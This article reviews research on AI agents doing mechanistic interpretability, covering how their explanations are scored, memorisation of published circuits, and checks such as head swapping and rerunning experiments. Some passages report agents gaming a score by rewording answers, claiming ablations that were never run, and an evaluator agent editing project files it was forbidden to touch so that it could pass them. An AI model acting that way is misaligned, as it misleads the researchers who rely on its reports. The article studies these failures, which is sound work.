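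Many of the coding errors were mundane, such as getting array dimensions wrong, misusing library functions, or miscounting positions because of the special token at the start of each input. Khan and colleagues think better tools could fix many of these errors without changing how the agents reason.

Running HYVE on the whole benchmark cost about $148 with Claude, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $34 with Gemini, or less than a dollar per component in each case.

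### Right answers without a test

To measure what testing contributes, Khan and colleagues ran HYVE without step 3, so that the agent's first hypothesis became its final answer. The table shows how the scores changed, in percentage points for the labels and task descriptions.

| Model | Labels | Description score | Task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −4 | −0.01 | −3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −6 | −0.07 | −10 |
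| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −7 | −0.06 | −14 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | +1 | −0.01 | −1 |

Most of the drops are small. The drops for Claude's and Gemini's task descriptions are larger, but the agents still got most of those answers right without testing anything.

Scoring final answers is a problem because, in a model this small, an agent that knows the task can nearly work out what each part does. If a model reports the fraction of x's and consists of an MLP followed by a head, the MLP probably detects x's and the head probably averages. Describing the task is even easier, because the agent sees examples of it and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with what it found inside the model. A correct task description is therefore very weak evidence that the agent understood the circuit. Khan and colleagues argue that nobody should accept a hypothesis as a mechanistic explanation without a causal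 test, even if it turns out to be right.

Claude Code, a general coding agent running on the same Claude model as HYVE, also attempted 31 of the tasks, with the same information but free to choose its own method. It ran a causal test in 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and in the other 4 worked out the task from the examples without loading the model under study. Its descriptions of individual components were worse than HYVE's, but both agents described the whole task correctly 77% of the time. The task descriptions alone would therefore not have shown that Claude Code ran no causal test in 16 of the 31 cases.

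Agents can also pursue a higher score instead of a better explanation. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for testing hypotheses about sparse autoencoder features. They scored each description by how well another language model could use it to predict where the feature is active, and the agent could check its score as it worked. The agent averaged 81.6%, slightly less than the 83.8% of Delphi, a standard tool that writes a description in one pass. In one run, the agent tested four theories and then reworded its answer 45 times to gain about two points. It rarely used its tool for checking how a feature changes the model's output, since the results couldn't raise its score.

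Human experts averaged only 67.6% on the same features. One expert described a feature as responding to parts of "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and this description scored 59% on predicting which sentences activate the feature. Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' descriptions were better and that the scoring method penalised their detail. This is plausible, but they judged the descriptions by criteria they had written themselves.

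### An addition circuit in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tested HYVE on a trained model, Llama-3-8B, using problems of the form "A+B+C=". They took ten components from or near a circuit that Mamidanna and colleagues had found, and determined the reference roles with their own interventions on 99 problems that the model got right. They deliberately included four components that look important but aren't. The table shows how often the model still answers correctly when a single component is removed.

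| Component | Reference role | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | brings A to the final position | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | brings B | 37% |
| Head 15.3 | brings C | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | backup for C | 98% |
| Head 16.1 | second backup for C | no drop |
| MLP 20 | computes something the model needs, but not the answer itself | 74% |
| MLP 29 | output favours the answer, but the model doesn't need it | 100% |
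| MLP 31 | the same | 99% |
| Heads 26.3 and 28.18 | the same | 100% each |

Three people rated each agent's ten descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight fully right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six fully right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro got one fully right, two partly right and seven wrong, although it had the highest description score on the tiny models.

Gemini's most common mistake was to assume that a component helps cause the answer because the answer can be read from its output. When the logit lens is applied to MLP 31, the right answer is among the top five tokens 57% of the time, yet the model hardly needs this MLP. The right answer is in the top five only 5% of the time for MLP 20, but removing that MLP lowers accuracy by 26 points. In the tiny models, every listed component did matter, so an agent could assume this without being wrong. HYVE's standard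 prompt describes the listed components as causally relevant. If Khan and colleagues kept that wording for Llama, it would have encouraged Gemini's mistake.

Claude's work on head 16.1 is the best evidence that the loop can be worth the effort. The head attends mostly to C, so Claude first guessed that it was a main carrier of C and predicted that removing it would cause many errors. Accuracy didn't drop. Claude then guessed that the head was a backup that would matter only if heads 15.3 and 15.31 were also missing. When it removed all three, accuracy was much lower than with only those two removed. In Khan and colleagues' own measurements, accuracy was 41% with the two heads removed and 12% with all three removed. The agent could not have worked this out from examples of addition, and removing head 16.1 alone would have made it look as if the head does nothing. Still, this is one circuit,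 and the team that designed HYVE also wrote the reference roles.

### Comparing agents with published explanations

For most circuits in trained models, the obvious way to check an agent's answers is to compare them with published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay et al., 2026) did this for six tasks. Two were versions of the John and Mary task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M, and a third was Greater-Than. In the other three, a model had to complete an acronym, recall an object's colour, or say what was in a box. The circuits ranged from 8 to 64 heads.

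The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations, using prompts it wrote itself. It made about 14 tool calls per component, over four or five rounds. The judge, GPT-5, then matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The agent scored a point each time GPT-5 picked the description of the right group of components.

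The agent did fairly well, but it had no consistent advantage over a much simpler single-pass baseline. In the baseline, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote its explanation from a fixed set of experimental results and could not run more experiments. The agent's own experiments may have added little, or the comparison may have been unable to detect what they added.

The matching is a lenient test. Greater-Than has only two published descriptions, one for the heads and one for the MLPs, and the acronym task has three. An explanation can also be closest to the right description and still be wrong about the mechanism. In one run on Name Mover Head 9.9, the agent concluded that the head itself identifies the person who isn't acting, and that this works only for human names. According to Wang and colleagues, the head copies whichever name it attends to, and the S-Inhibition Heads steer its attention. A judge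 choosing among six descriptions would probably still have picked the one for Name Mover Heads. The agent also wrote that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

Sometimes the published description is itself doubtful, as with the supposed previous-token head in Pythia. In the task about boxes, researchers had described 40 heads as fetching the right object. Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 on 500 prompts. One head attended most to the right object 90% of the time, and another did so only 2% of the time. In 66% of cases, the object that a third head's output favoured most was a wrong one. An agent that accurately reported such exceptions could have lost points for it.

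### Memory or evidence?

The agent may also have had some of the answers in advance. When Haklay and colleagues simply asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the John and Mary circuit, it correctly listed all three Name Mover Heads, all four S-Inhibition Heads and all four Induction Heads by layer and number. Its mistakes included adding two extra heads to the three Duplicate Token Heads. GPT-5, the judge, described the circuit less accurately. For example, it said that head 10.7 lowers the score of the repeated name, when the head lowers the score of the correct name.

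None of this was obvious from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its explanations didn't use the published names for the heads, and it didn't reproduce the published roles perfectly. A researcher who read the transcripts without testing for memorisation could easily have taken the results for discoveries.

Claude could also guess a mechanism from the task itself. It said it didn't know the published study of the box task, but it still outlined a mechanism much like the published one, which links each object to its box, finds the box named in the question, and fetches the object. Avoiding famous circuits, as Khan and colleagues did, therefore makes it less likely that an agent is recalling published results, but doesn't prevent it from guessing.

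To find out how much the agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results on the John and Mary task. They shuffled each result, for example by assigning the logit lens probabilities to the wrong tokens, and gave the agent a mixture:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

With α = 0 the agent receives the real results, and with α = 1 it receives only shuffled ones. If it answered from memory alone, its accuracy should be about the same at every α. Accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 but then fell substantially for both the agent and the single-pass baseline, so memory alone can't explain their scores.

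The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret, because the agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible through the noise. Suppose a head's output gives "John" a probability of 0.9. At α = 0.7, "John" still has about 0.27, while a random word has 0.63. But the random word changes from prompt to prompt and the right name is always there, so a careful reader could still find it. The drop at the end is also limited evidence, because an agent told to rely only on its results might report nonsense when it sees nonsense, even if it remembers the right answer. So the experiment shows that the evidence affected the answers, but not that the agent could have reached them without having read about the circuit.

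### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, the model should behave much the same when they trade weights. The researchers swap the two heads' QK weights, which determine where each head attends, and measure how far the model's next-token predictions move. Then they do the same with the OV weights, which determine what each head writes. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is the average of the two effects:

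distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. For two probability distributions, it is the average KL divergence of each distribution from the midpoint of the two.

The agent sorts heads into groups that supposedly share a function, and the distances show whether heads are closer to their own group than to other groups. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, the score is about 0.67. A score near 1 means the head is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The table gives the average scores for several ways of grouping the heads.

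| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average | Best single run of either system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| John and Mary, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

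Published groups beat random ones on every task, so the distance measures something related to function. Within a task, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published groups. The rank correlation was 0.74 for GPT-2 small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for three other tasks, but only 0.03 for Pythia. In practice, one could run an agent several times and keep the grouping with the highest score.

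But the published groups' scores are low for a scale that goes up to 1. Either the heads within each group don't function very similarly, or the distance is a rough measure of function. There are two reasons to suspect the distance. Two heads that barely affect the task will look interchangeable even if they do different things. Two heads in distant layers could also do the same job but read differently encoded inputs, so swapping them would hurt the model's performance.

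The test also scores only the grouping. If an agent grouped the three Name Mover Heads but described them as detecting punctuation, the group would score just as well. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

### Rerunning the experiments

Another approach is to check the work itself. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent, MechEvalAgent, that reads an interpretability project's report, inspects the code and reruns it. They tried it on 30 projects: ten in which an AI agent had tried to replicate a published result, ten in which an AI agent had explored an open question, and ten written by people.

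In a replication of the John and Mary circuit, an AI agent concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, but its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. The negative figure means that the circuit on its own gave the wrong name a slightly higher score than the right one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was remembering the published conclusion. In another project, an agent claimed to have found an important circuit, although removing it did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components. A third agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so leaving out the other examples made the result look worse.

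A description can therefore be correct even when the experiment behind it is worthless, and comparing final answers can't detect this. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan's 2025 talk about an earlier stage of the same project, gives more examples. One agent's "validation" step checked only whether a component was on the agent's own list. Other agents claimed to have run ablations that weren't in their code.

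MechEvalAgent's verdicts matched human experts' more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found and reported 51 others. When it could read only the report, or could see the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45%, partly because it gave too many projects failing verdicts. Human reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour on the AI agents' projects and about an hour on those written by people.

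These numbers have limitations. The three experts were authors of the study, and each project had only one expert reviewer. MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times, and a problem counted if it appeared in any review, which tends to make the list longer. Some of the problems were minor, such as repeated blocks of code.

In early runs, the evaluator sometimes played down negative evidence or edited a project's files so that it could give a pass, even though its instructions forbade editing them. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tightened its instructions, which nearly eliminated the behaviour. The evaluator still missed 20 problems that people caught. In one case, an agent had presented a neuron's effect on a single translation task as its average effect across all the tasks. Tan acknowledged in the talk that the team did not know how to evaluate the evaluator.

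### What newer models change

Models are now stronger than the ones Haklay and colleagues and Khan and colleagues tested, and newer systems put more emphasis on checking. *Mechanist* (2026), for example, runs on Claude Opus 4.7 and has separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, verifying the results and deciding what to revise. More sophisticated tools don't necessarily help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not given interpretability agents a clear advantage.

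*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones based on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, on sparse autoencoder features instead of heads or MLPs. Each agent had to find the feature that best represents a given concept, such as text in Portuguese, among the 131,072 features at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The benchmark compared the agent's choice with a reference feature chosen by experts.

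The best agent's features were nearly as good as the experts' at distinguishing texts about the concept from similar texts, scoring 92.9 out of 100 compared with 98.9. The agent's features were much worse at changing what the model writes when the researchers strengthened them, scoring 31.5 compared with the experts' 57.8. Tan and colleagues take this gap as a sign that agents are weak at causal validation, but it partly reflects the agents' tools. The agents could measure only which texts activated a feature and couldn't try strengthening one before they chose.

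The agents handled their own measurements unevenly. While looking for a feature for cats, Claude Opus 5 found one that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", found that it responded to those too, and correctly concluded that it was detecting the letters "cat". On the Portuguese task, the same model wrote a sensible set of matched sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English. But the feature it chose was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), and strengthening it did not make Gemma write any Portuguese.
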